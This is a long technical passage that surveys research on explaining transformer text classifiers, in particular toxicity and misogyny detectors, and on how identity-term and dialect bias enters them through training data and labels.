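Neither study used a transformer, where attention is harder to interpret. BERT-base produces 144 sets of weights for every text, one for each head in each layer. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "gay" also contains information from the other words, so a high weight on it doesn't necessarily mean that "gay" itself mattered. Attention weights also have no sign, so a word that is evidence against a violation can still have a large weight.

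*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It combined the attention weights of all layers into one score per token and compared the result with LIME, Integrated Gradients and three related methods. The average tau between attention and the other methods was 0.17. The other methods agreed with each other even less, averaging 0.11, compared with 0.43 on an LSTM. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods put a pair of words in the same order about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

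This weakens the first argument against attention, because disagreement with LIME or gradients is weak evidence against it if those methods also disagree with each other. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods is not a measure of quality. Different rankings may reflect different aspects of the same computation, and two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

### Why saying a word twice breaks the sum

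Leemann and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the softmax inside attention. A linear model that gives the word "idiot" a weight of 3 scores a text containing only that word 3 above the offset, and a text containing it twice 6 above. In a transformer, the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. If both copies of the word have the same value vector $v$, the result is $\tfrac12 v+\tfrac12 v=v$, the same as for the single word. The later steps therefore receive the same input and return the same score for both texts.

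Their proposition extends this to every additive model, meaning a linear model in which the weight $w_i$ of a word may also depend on its position $i$. If the maximum text length is at least two tokens and some token has a non-zero weight at some position $j$ after the first, then no single-layer transformer, whatever its weights, gives the same score as the additive model for every text up to the maximum length. The proof compares a text of $j-1$ copies of that token with a text of $j$ copies. The additive model's scores for the two texts differ by $w_j$, but the transformer gives both the same score. The same argument covers several heads and several layers, because if all the vectors going into a layer are identical, so are all the vectors coming out.

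The proof makes two simplifications that matter for BERT. It leaves out position embeddings, which would distinguish the first "idiot" from the second. It also takes the score from one of the repeated words, whereas BERT takes it from the CLS token, which also attends to itself. If CLS attends equally to all tokens, it gives itself half of its attention in a one-word text and a third in a two-word text, so its vector carries some information about the text's length. Leemann and colleagues discuss only the position embeddings. They argue that the feed-forward step would have to undo the softmax for more possible texts than a network of realistic size can handle. This is plausible but not a proof, since a network can compute a function without storing a separate answer for every text.

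They also tested unmodified models. They generated texts of about 15 words each from ten words with known weights, and labelled them using a linear rule. After training, they gave the models the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times. Ordinary feed-forward networks produced scores that rose with each repetition, as the rule required. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 returned almost the same score however often the word was repeated, and adding layers did not help. As a result, BERT's SHAP scores for "perfect" were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, compared with the rule in the data.

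As a replacement, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, a simplified model that gives each token two scores. The value $v$ is the log odds the token would produce alone. The importance $s$ determines how much the token counts when others are present:

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The score is thus a weighted average of the values, not a sum. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers deleted up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new score with a squared error up to 70% lower than that of the next best method.

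A SLALOM with fixed scores cannot describe a sentence that is hateful even though each of its words is harmless alone. It averages the words' values, and an average cannot be higher than the highest value.

### Five answers for two words

A small example shows how far the methods can diverge even when nothing about the model is hidden. Suppose a classifier is exactly a SLALOM. "Idiot" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "kind" has a value of −1 and an importance of 0. The weights for a text with both words are $e^2/(e^2+1)=0.88$ and 0.12, so the score is

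$$0.88\times 3+0.12\times(-1)=2.52$$

Without "kind" the score is 3, and without "idiot" it is −1. The formula gives no score for an empty text, so let that score be 0. For the methods that use slopes, let each word's embedding consist of just its importance and its value.

| Method | What counts as absence | "idiot" | "kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Nothing, only tiny changes | 3.48 | −0.12 |
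| Integrated Gradients | A vector of zeros | 2.81 | −0.28 |
| LIME, with no weight on the empty text | Deletion | 3.52 | −0.48 |
| SHAP | Deletion, with the empty text at 0 | 3.26 | −0.74 |
| Attention weight | Nothing | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Actual effect of the word, found by deleting it | Deletion | 3.52 | −0.48 |

The SHAP score for "kind" is the average of two changes. Adding "kind" first changes the score from 0 to −1, and adding it second changes the score from 3 to 2.52, so the average is −0.74. A user who sees this will probably expect the score to rise by 0.74 if "kind" is deleted, but it rises by only 0.48. The SHAP score also depends on the invented score for the empty text. If the empty text scored −1 instead of 0, the SHAP score for "kind" would be −0.24.

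In the table, LIME's scores match the effect of deletion only because of how LIME weights the texts. If it weighted all four possible texts equally, including the empty one, its scores would match SHAP's.

The problem is worse if we replace "kind" with a mild insult. Let "stupid" have a value of 1 and the same importance as "idiot". Together the two words score 2, the average of 1 and 3. The SHAP score for "stupid" is zero, the average of +1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, but deleting "stupid" raises the score from 2 to 3. In a weighted average, a word raises the score if its value is above that of the rest of the text and lowers it if its value is below. The combined score that Leemann and colleagues propose for ranking words, $v\,e^{s}$, misses this because it is positive whenever the word's value is positive.

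### When the scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such failures extend beyond odd examples. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

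Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves when one input changes a little, and has two candidate answers, for example "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only the importance score and has to choose. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly detecting one behaviour and specificity the chance of correctly detecting the other, each in the worst case over all the models that behave that way. For any complete and linear method and any rule for reading its scores,

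$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves the same.

When a function has a single input, completeness forces the score to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, the total change between the baseline $x'$ and the actual input $x$. If the function rises by 1 between them, the score is 1 whether the function is rising, flat or falling at $x$.

The result requires that the input can vary over a range around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the region the user asks about. The possible models must also include functions that behave in any of the ways in question near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. The result concerns what a user can infer when any such model is possible, so it does not show that the scores are useless for every model that training produces.

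Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the image datasets. The gradient provably gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes to the input, because it measures how the model's output responds to such changes.

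The paper includes no tests on text, and its theorem fits some questions about text better than others. The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, though according to the paper the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. That arguably includes a token that can be replaced by any of 30,000 others, but not one that can only be kept or deleted. The zero score for "stupid" shows that SHAP scores can be misleading even when tokens are only kept or deleted.

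Their paper also reviews a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose scores change smoothly with the input can fail to show users how to reverse a decision when the input is close to the decision boundary. In moderation, such inputs are the posts that only just cross the threshold.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which the output depends on those inputs, with no false alarms. Many questions about a post need far fewer queries. To find out whether the trolls comment would pass if the writer were straight, an engineer can replace "gay" with "straight" and run the classifier once more.

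### Texts that nobody would write

Querying the classifier directly still requires choosing which texts to give it, and deleting words often produces strange ones. LIME and SHAP might shorten the trolls comment to "gay of trolls" or "I'm and these". The classifier learned from posts that people wrote, and nothing in its training determined how it should score such fragments. If the score drops when "sick" is deleted, the word may have mattered, or the classifier may be reacting unpredictably to broken English.

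Masking has a similar problem. BERT's pre-training included mask tokens in only a small share of positions, and fine-tuning normally includes none, but SHAP may mask nearly the whole comment. Integrated Gradients uses inputs even further from real text, because a vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "gay" does not correspond to any word.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection against tests that remove the most important parts of an image and measure the drop in the score, because the drop might come from the image being unfamiliar to the model. They found no experiment that could show whether a bad result came from the altered data, a faulty model or a faulty explanation method, so they turned to axioms. The objection also applies to part of the evidence against additive scores. Leemann and colleagues trained their models on varied texts and then tested them on the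 word "perfect" repeated many times, which almost never occurs in such data.

Filling each gap with a likely word avoids fragments. For "I'm ___ and sick of these trolls", a language model might fill the gap with "tired". The text is then natural, but the score for "gay" now describes the difference between "gay" and "tired", and another replacement would give another score. Filling gaps from context can also assign importance to words the classifier ignores. If an ignored word makes an insult more likely in the gap, its presence changes the classifier's expected score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two studies in which this version of SHAP gave large scores to irrelevant inputs.

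### The case for an approximate answer

Supporters of these methods can accept most of this. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, so they asked only that it match the model's behaviour near the text in question. A linear model can be accurate for small variations of one post even if the classifier is not linear overall. The theorem of Leemann and colleagues rules out an additive model that is exact for all texts, but it sets no minimum for the error on variants of a single post.

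Their own results support this defence. One test on film reviews used only each method's ranking of the words, not the size of the scores. For BERT, LIME got 0.024, SHAP 0.026 and the best version of SLALOM 0.023 (lower is better), so LIME and SHAP ranked the words about as well as SLALOM. Integrated Gradients and plain gradients did much worse, at 0.557 and 0.611. A good ranking may be enough for a moderator who only wants to know which words to look at first.

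Rough scores can also be enough to expose a bad shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME highlighted "Posting", a word from the message headers. A count in the training data confirmed the problem, since the word appeared in 22% of the posts and 99% of those were about atheism. The diagnosis did not depend on the exact size of the score. That classifier was not a transformer, but the same check is possible for any model whose training data are available.

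How well the defence works depends on how far "near" extends. Deleting one word from a seven-word comment is a large change, and can reverse the meaning if the word is "not". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist when a model is strongly non-linear even close to the text. They suggested measuring how well the linear model predicts the classifier's scores on the sampled variants, and showing users the result. A poor fit would be a reason to discard the importance scores for that post, but a good fit doesn't show that the linear model would hold for other comments a person might have written, because LIME measures fit only on the same word-deleted fragments.

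## Tests of whether importance scores find the real cause

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four importance methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one film review. One gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the review, another gradient method and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling score. An engineer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with good reviews could not tell from these scores whether it has.

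To choose between the methods, researchers would need to compare their scores with the classifier's real reason, which nobody knows. They work around this in three ways. They can plant a cause in the training data, so that they know the answer in advance. They can delete the highest-scoring words and measure how much the prediction changes. Or they can compare the scores with the words that people marked as the reason for a label.

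### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted causes. They used two collections of film reviews, one with short texts and one with texts about ten times as long, and a collection of Wikipedia comments of which 9% were toxic. They invented tokens that occurred nowhere in these data, inserted them at random places into copies of some texts, and relabelled the copies according to a rule. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of rule:

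- **Single token:** one invented token always means "toxic" and another always means "acceptable".
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that models learn from real data. For example, when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", the rest of the review has little effect on a BERT classifier's prediction. This shortcut depends on a combination of tokens, because "3" means nothing alone.

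The researchers then checked that their models used the planted rules. On test texts labelled by the rule, the models trained with planted tokens were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore have decided these predictions, so a faithful method should rank them first.

Precision at k measures how often it does. It is the share of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. A method that always finds one token of a pair and misses the other gets 0.5. These are the results for the Wikipedia comments, for BERT and for an LSTM:

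| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | – | – | – |
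| LIME, 3,000 variants | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The L2 norm in the first row is the length of a token's gradient vector:

$$\phi_i=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ik}}\right)^2}$$

It shows how strongly a token affects the score but not in which direction, and other researchers had dismissed it for that reason. On BERT it was the best method, with a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 across all nine combinations of dataset and rule. On the LSTM it was among the worst, so a method that works on one architecture can fail on another. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

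A method that finds a simple shortcut can still miss a more complex one. In the toxicity data, LIME found every planted token when the shortcut was a single token, but only 59% of them when the shortcut required two tokens together. An auditor who had tested LIME only on single-token shortcuts would have trusted it too much.

Settings that few users think about also mattered. With 100 random variants instead of 3,000, LIME's precision on single tokens fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Integrated Gradients with the mask-token baseline fell from 0.69 to 0.27 when the researchers explained the probability instead of the logit. That choice hardly affects plain gradients, because converting a logit to a probability multiplies all the slopes for a text by the same factor and keeps their ranking the same. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes from many points, and the factor differs from point to point, so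 the ranking can change. Taking the mean of a token's 768 slopes, instead of the length of the vector they form, lowered the gradient method's precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the mean, had found planted tokens in film reviews only 12–13% of the time.

All these figures come from one training run per model and from English texts. The planted tokens are also unusually clean, because they have no other meaning and no training example contradicts the rule. "Gay" occurs in harmless posts as well as abusive ones, so a classifier's reliance on it will be weaker and will vary with the context. Someone investigating a real error also doesn't know whether there is a shortcut or how many words it involves. An engineer can plant a shortcut of the suspected kind in a copy of the training data, retrain, and see which method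 finds it. Bastings and colleagues intend the test to be used this way, but only people who have the training data can do it.

### Deleting the words that scored highest

Deletion tests need no retraining and work on any text. Let $r$ be the highest-scoring words of a text $x$, and $p$ the probability of the class that the model predicted. The two standard measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

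Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the top words, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and should be low, because the top words alone should reproduce the prediction. The linear filter from earlier gave the trolls comment a probability of 0.77 and "gay" a weight of 1.3. Deleting "gay" lowers the probability to 0.48, so comprehensiveness is about 0.3. Keeping only "gay" lowers it to 0.57, so sufficiency is about 0.2.

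Neither number looks impressive, although the filter's weights explain its score perfectly. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem with two linear models of four inputs. One has the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Comprehensiveness is the average drop from the original output as the inputs are deleted one after another, most important first. For the first model the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For the second the average is 0.90. The explanations are exact in both cases, and the second model scores better only because it relies on fewer inputs.

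Redundancy further lowers the highest achievable score. If a classifier reacts to either of two insults, deleting the first changes nothing, however important it is. Edin and colleagues searched all possible deletion orders on a set of short restaurant and shop reviews and found that the best achievable score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models. Ranking several methods on a single model is safer, since correcting for the limits rarely changed the ranking.

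Deletion tests are also somewhat circular. Edin and colleagues cite the objection that a deletion test is itself an importance method, so it may only measure how much another method resembles it. Deletion also produces strange texts, which make the test results hard to interpret, as they do LIME and SHAP scores.

These weaknesses matter for a recent finding about fairness. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT, a BERT model pre-trained on legal texts, to predict which human rights a case before the European Court of Human Rights concerns. They then trained it again with an extra penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. The penalty pushes apart the vectors of opposite words for warmth and competence. According to a theory in psychology, people judge social groups by these two qualities.

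The penalty did not make the predictions fairer. The average gap in prediction rates went from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. But the SHAP explanations got worse on sufficiency, which measures how much the predicted probability changes when only the top-ranked tokens are kept. With the top 5% of tokens, it changed by 0.128 for the original model and 0.170 for the retrained one, and sufficiency worsened in all five training runs. Comprehensiveness hardly changed. Pairing the same words at random had almost the same effect on sufficiency, so the theory of stereotypes did not explain the result. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors cannot use the quality of explanations as a substitute for measuring fairness.

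That conclusion seems right, since one measure moved and the other didn't. It is less clear whether the explanations became less *faithful*, because the study compares raw deletion scores between differently trained models, which Edin and colleagues advise against even for models that differ only in their random seed. The scores may instead have changed because the retrained model spreads its decision over more words, or because it reacts differently to a text that is almost all mask tokens. One result for the original model points towards the second possibility. Keeping 10% of the tokens instead of 1% barely improved sufficiency, from 0.129 to 0.128, which is odd if the extra words were the next most important ones.

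### Comparing scores with human highlights

Human highlights are the easiest standard to understand, but they are the least suitable for studying errors because they show what the model should have done. Annotators also disagree about which words to highlight. *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the dataset of the same name, measured the words two annotators both highlighted as a share of the words either highlighted. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for random highlights.

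Methods that do well on one test often do badly on another. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with good deletion scores often miss the words that people mark as evidence. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), which used HateXplain and a second dataset, attention weights matched the human highlights best. Masking the top words from Integrated Gradients lowered the model's confidence most, while masking LIME's top words had little effect. Plain gradients did best in the tests with planted shortcuts.

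For a false positive, there is often nothing to compare the importance scores with, and even a match would not explain much about the error. The HateXplain researchers trained a BERT model to attend to the words that people had highlighted, and reported that the model attended to the correct words in many of its false positives.

### When disagreement is a fault

Because there is no agreed standard, people tend to run several methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work. Of them, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, but not about exact scores, which they did not consider comparable between methods.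 When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to a second group, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide in 86% of their answers.

Krishna and colleagues also measured how much six methods disagreed when applied to an LSTM on news sentences. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words were in the same position in both rankings. This measure is strict, since moving one word to the top shifts the others. Agreement was higher, up to 0.61 for two gradient methods, when they counted only whether the same words appeared in the top 11, in any order.

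Comparing how methods rank every word in a text can also exaggerate their disagreement. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show heat maps for a film review in which almost every method highlights "technically". But the average Kendall's tau between the rankings is 0.01, because most of the ranked words hardly matter.

But this cannot account for all the disagreement on transformers. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two fast ways of approximating the same Shapley values. In the earlier study by Neely and colleagues, the two methods' rankings on short film reviews had an average tau of 0.81 for an LSTM and 0.04 for DistilBERT. Both figures include the unimportant words, so the measure alone can't explain the difference. If two methods for estimating the same quantity produce unrelated rankings, at least one of them must be inaccurate.

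Other disagreements are harmless because the methods measure different things. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives every word one score for necessity and another for sufficiency. A word is necessary if the classifier would not have flagged the text without it. It is sufficient if its presence would lead the classifier to flag the text, whatever the other words were. Sufficiency here is a property of a word, unlike the deletion measure of the same name. In a post with five insults, each may be sufficient and none necessary. A method that deletes one word at a time would then correctly give all five low scores, and a method that tests each word alone would correctly give them high ones.

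Balkır and colleagues found that different combinations of the two scores for identity terms correspond to different kinds of false positives. Suppose a classifier flags the trolls comment. If "gay" is sufficient, the classifier will flag almost any post containing the word. If "gay" is necessary but not sufficient, the classifier is reacting to the word combined with something else, perhaps "sick". The first problem affects far more users, but a single importance score can be the same in both cases.

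### Real errors of a misogyny classifier

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) looked directly at errors. They fine-tuned BERT on 4,000 English tweets, nearly half of them misogynous, and a second model on Italian tweets. The English model flagged 49% of the acceptable tweets in the test set, and 93% of those that contained one common slur.

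It also flagged "You are a smart woman", which the researchers had written themselves. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability of misogyny by 0.48, and no other word made a difference of more than about 0.01. The methods gave these scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1 for each text:

| Word | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Sampling and Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
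| You | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Sampling and Occlusion measures the effect of removing a word while varying the words around it. Both Sampling and Occlusion and SHAP clearly identified the word that caused the error, but Integrated Gradients scored "woman" as evidence against misogyny. Another invented sentence, "Ann is in the kitchen", got a misogyny probability of 0.53, compared with 0.14 for "David is in the kitchen". SHAP gave "Ann" and "kitchen" equal positive scores, while Integrated Gradients gave both words negative scores.

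Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and Sampling and Occlusion and advise against gradients and attention, whereas gradients did best on BERT in the planted-shortcut test. This apparent conflict mostly disappears if we look only at the top-ranked token. In all four English texts that the paper shows the model flagging, the token with the highest gradient score is also the one whose deletion lowered the probability most. The gradient scores are harder to read because they are all positive and close together, but someone who wants to know which word to test first could use either method.

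The evidence for the recommendation is also weak. It comes from a handful of examples, the researchers used their own expectations as the human standard, and they judged faithfulness by deleting words, which favours methods that themselves work by removing words.

SHAP goes wrong on one Italian example, a sexual remark about a woman that begins with a vulgar two-word exclamation. People often use the exclamation without misogynous meaning, and the model missed the remark, giving it a probability of only 0.03. Deleting the first word raised the probability by 0.95, and deleting the second raised it by 0.80. SHAP scored the first word at −0.69 but the second at only −0.01. The second word is an insult to women when it stands alone, so it raises the probability in some of the word combinations SHAP tests and lowers it in others, and the two effects probably cancel. A moderator who read the scores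 would conclude that the second word didn't matter. The example also shows that some false negatives have a trigger that can be found by deleting words.

### Preferences built into the methods

An importance method may also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random so that there was nothing to learn. They then fine-tuned BERT and its recent redesign, ModernBERT, ten times each and recorded which token each of six importance methods ranked first.

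If a method had no preference, its top token would be equally likely to fall on each of the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For the full stops and commas, plain gradients had a distance of 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the text. The distances for Integrated Gradients were 0.11 and 0.16, though on ModernBERT it preferred full stops to commas. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread. For choices between kinds of token, this was true in four of the six.

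Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlier among the methods is more likely to be wrong. I would be even more cautious if the outlier were plain gradients, since a model trained on random labels can still react more strongly to its first token, and a higher gradient score for that token would then be correct. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not show whether the outlier was wrong. Both were close to zero for every method, because deleting a token hardly changes the output of a model that has learned nothing.

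The second experiment used real sentences. The models had to recognise texts that describe causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, which the researchers put in all six possible orders. Both models scored above 0.98. For BERT, the word with the highest importance score came from the last sentence slightly too often, especially in texts without causal language. In those texts the methods also picked more punctuation and function words.

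A toxic comment that a classifier misses is in a similar position. The model has put it in the non-toxic class, which has no typical words, so there may be no strong signal for a method to find. The method's own biases would then have more influence on the ranking. This may be why Integrated Gradients ranked "away", "war" and "to" highest in one toxic comment that Dhara and Sheth's model missed.

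### Few tests separate wrong predictions from right ones

Most of these studies average over all predictions, so a method could do well overall and fail on the errors. Some come close to comparing errors with correct predictions. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a measure of how similar SHAP scores are for texts with the same label, and recommend it for detecting misaligned predictions. But they report results by model and dataset, without separating right predictions from wrong ones. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that word-level explanations can identify individual biased predictions of hate speech classifiers, but are unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

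*Explain the Flag* (2026) tested written explanations more directly, by asking people to rate the reasons a hate speech system gave in prose. They rated the content of the explanations lower when the classification was wrong, though they still found the writing acceptable. These ratings measure plausibility, and lower ratings are to be expected because a justification for a wrong classification could hardly be correct.

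The best evidence on importance scores comes from a side experiment by Bastings and colleagues, who planted tokens so that the rule contradicted the original label. For example, they added the token for "negative" to a favourable review. The models predicted the label that the token indicated, so their predictions were wrong by the original label. The methods still found the planted tokens about as well as before. This suggests that being wrong does not in itself make a prediction harder to explain, at least when a strong and simple trigger caused it.

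Errors of neglect are different, because no token can represent information the model failed to use. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined wrong answers by large language models, comparing the token each model produced with the one it should have produced. In some cases the scores showed that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. In others the scores did not help explain the error, and the researchers had to trace the computation through the network's internal vectors, which did not always help either.

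## Tracing an error to the training data

An importance score for "gay" does not show why a classifier reacts to the word. Researchers can sometimes find the training examples responsible for an error, or change the data and check whether the error goes away.

### How a group name becomes a sign of abuse

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines a Jigsaw classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the 127,820 training comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. For "Muslim", the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%. "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

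Training favours the shortcut because, at these percentages, the word "gay" helps predict toxicity. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). A model that could detect only whether the word is present would incur an average penalty of 1.39 on those comments if it gave each one the general probability of toxicity, 0.096. Giving each one a probability of 0.58 would reduce the penalty to 0.68. A network that uses context could reduce it further by learning which uses of the word are abusive. But Dixon and colleagues note that with too few harmless examples, nothing in the training forces it to learn the difference.

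To correct the imbalance, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They measured bias on invented sentences by adding up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9. When they added the same number of random passages instead, the total was 77.7, so the improvement came from the harmless uses and not from the extra data. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The models were convolutional networks, an older design than BERT, but fine-tuning BERT rewards the same shortcut.

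### When the labels carry the bias

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a problem in the labels of two widely used collections of tweets. They estimated from each tweet's wording how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in one collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the other. An LSTM classifier trained on the first collection classified 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

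Sap and colleagues then had new annotators rate 1,351 of the tweets. Without information about dialect, annotators judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers for AAE tweets. When annotators saw the likely dialect and instructions to consider it, the figure was 33.1%. Some of the original labels therefore probably reflected annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a later study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Adding harmless examples would not help much if annotators labelled them as offensive.

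The same pattern appears in other datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested Toxic-BERT, a public fine-tuned BERT, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and did not match them for content, so part of the gap may come from what people wrote rather than from dialect. A matched pair of sentences gives clearer evidence about identity terms. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90.

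Commercial moderation services have the problem too. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them with about five million queries, including Amazon's, which uses models based on multilingual BERT. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many posts that opposed hate or reclaimed slurs, and missed hate speech that used coded language. The dialect problem also persists in larger models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found them 4% less accurate on African American language.

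### Penalising the weight on group names

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used importance scores to repair a model as well as to diagnose it. They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Then they computed importance scores with Sampling and Occlusion, the method that removes a word while varying its neighbours. The 20 words with the highest average scores included "jews", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim" alongside slurs. They retrained the model with an added penalty:

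$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}'+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary training loss, $S$ is a list of 25 group names, $\phi(w)$ is the importance score of a group name in training post $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty increases the loss when the model reacts to "muslim" regardless of the words around it. The model can still learn that certain combinations of words are hateful, because the score averages over many different neighbouring words.

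Kennedy and colleagues tested the result on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the group names. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations, so they counted every flag as a false positive. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick later repeated most of the experiments (*Reproducibility Report*, 2021). The table gives the results for models trained on Gab posts. Simple occlusion masks a word without varying its neighbours.

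| Treatment | News articles flagged, original | F1 on Gab, original | News articles flagged, replication | F1 on Gab, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 67.9 | 29.5% | 60.1 |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 10.2% | 63.4 | 15.7% | 57.8 |
| Weak penalty, Sampling and Occlusion | 16.8% | 69.5 | 25.4% | 64.2 |
| Strong penalty, Sampling and Occlusion | 9.9% | 66.7 | – | – |
| Penalty, simple occlusion | 10.6% | 64.1 | 9.8% | 56.5 |

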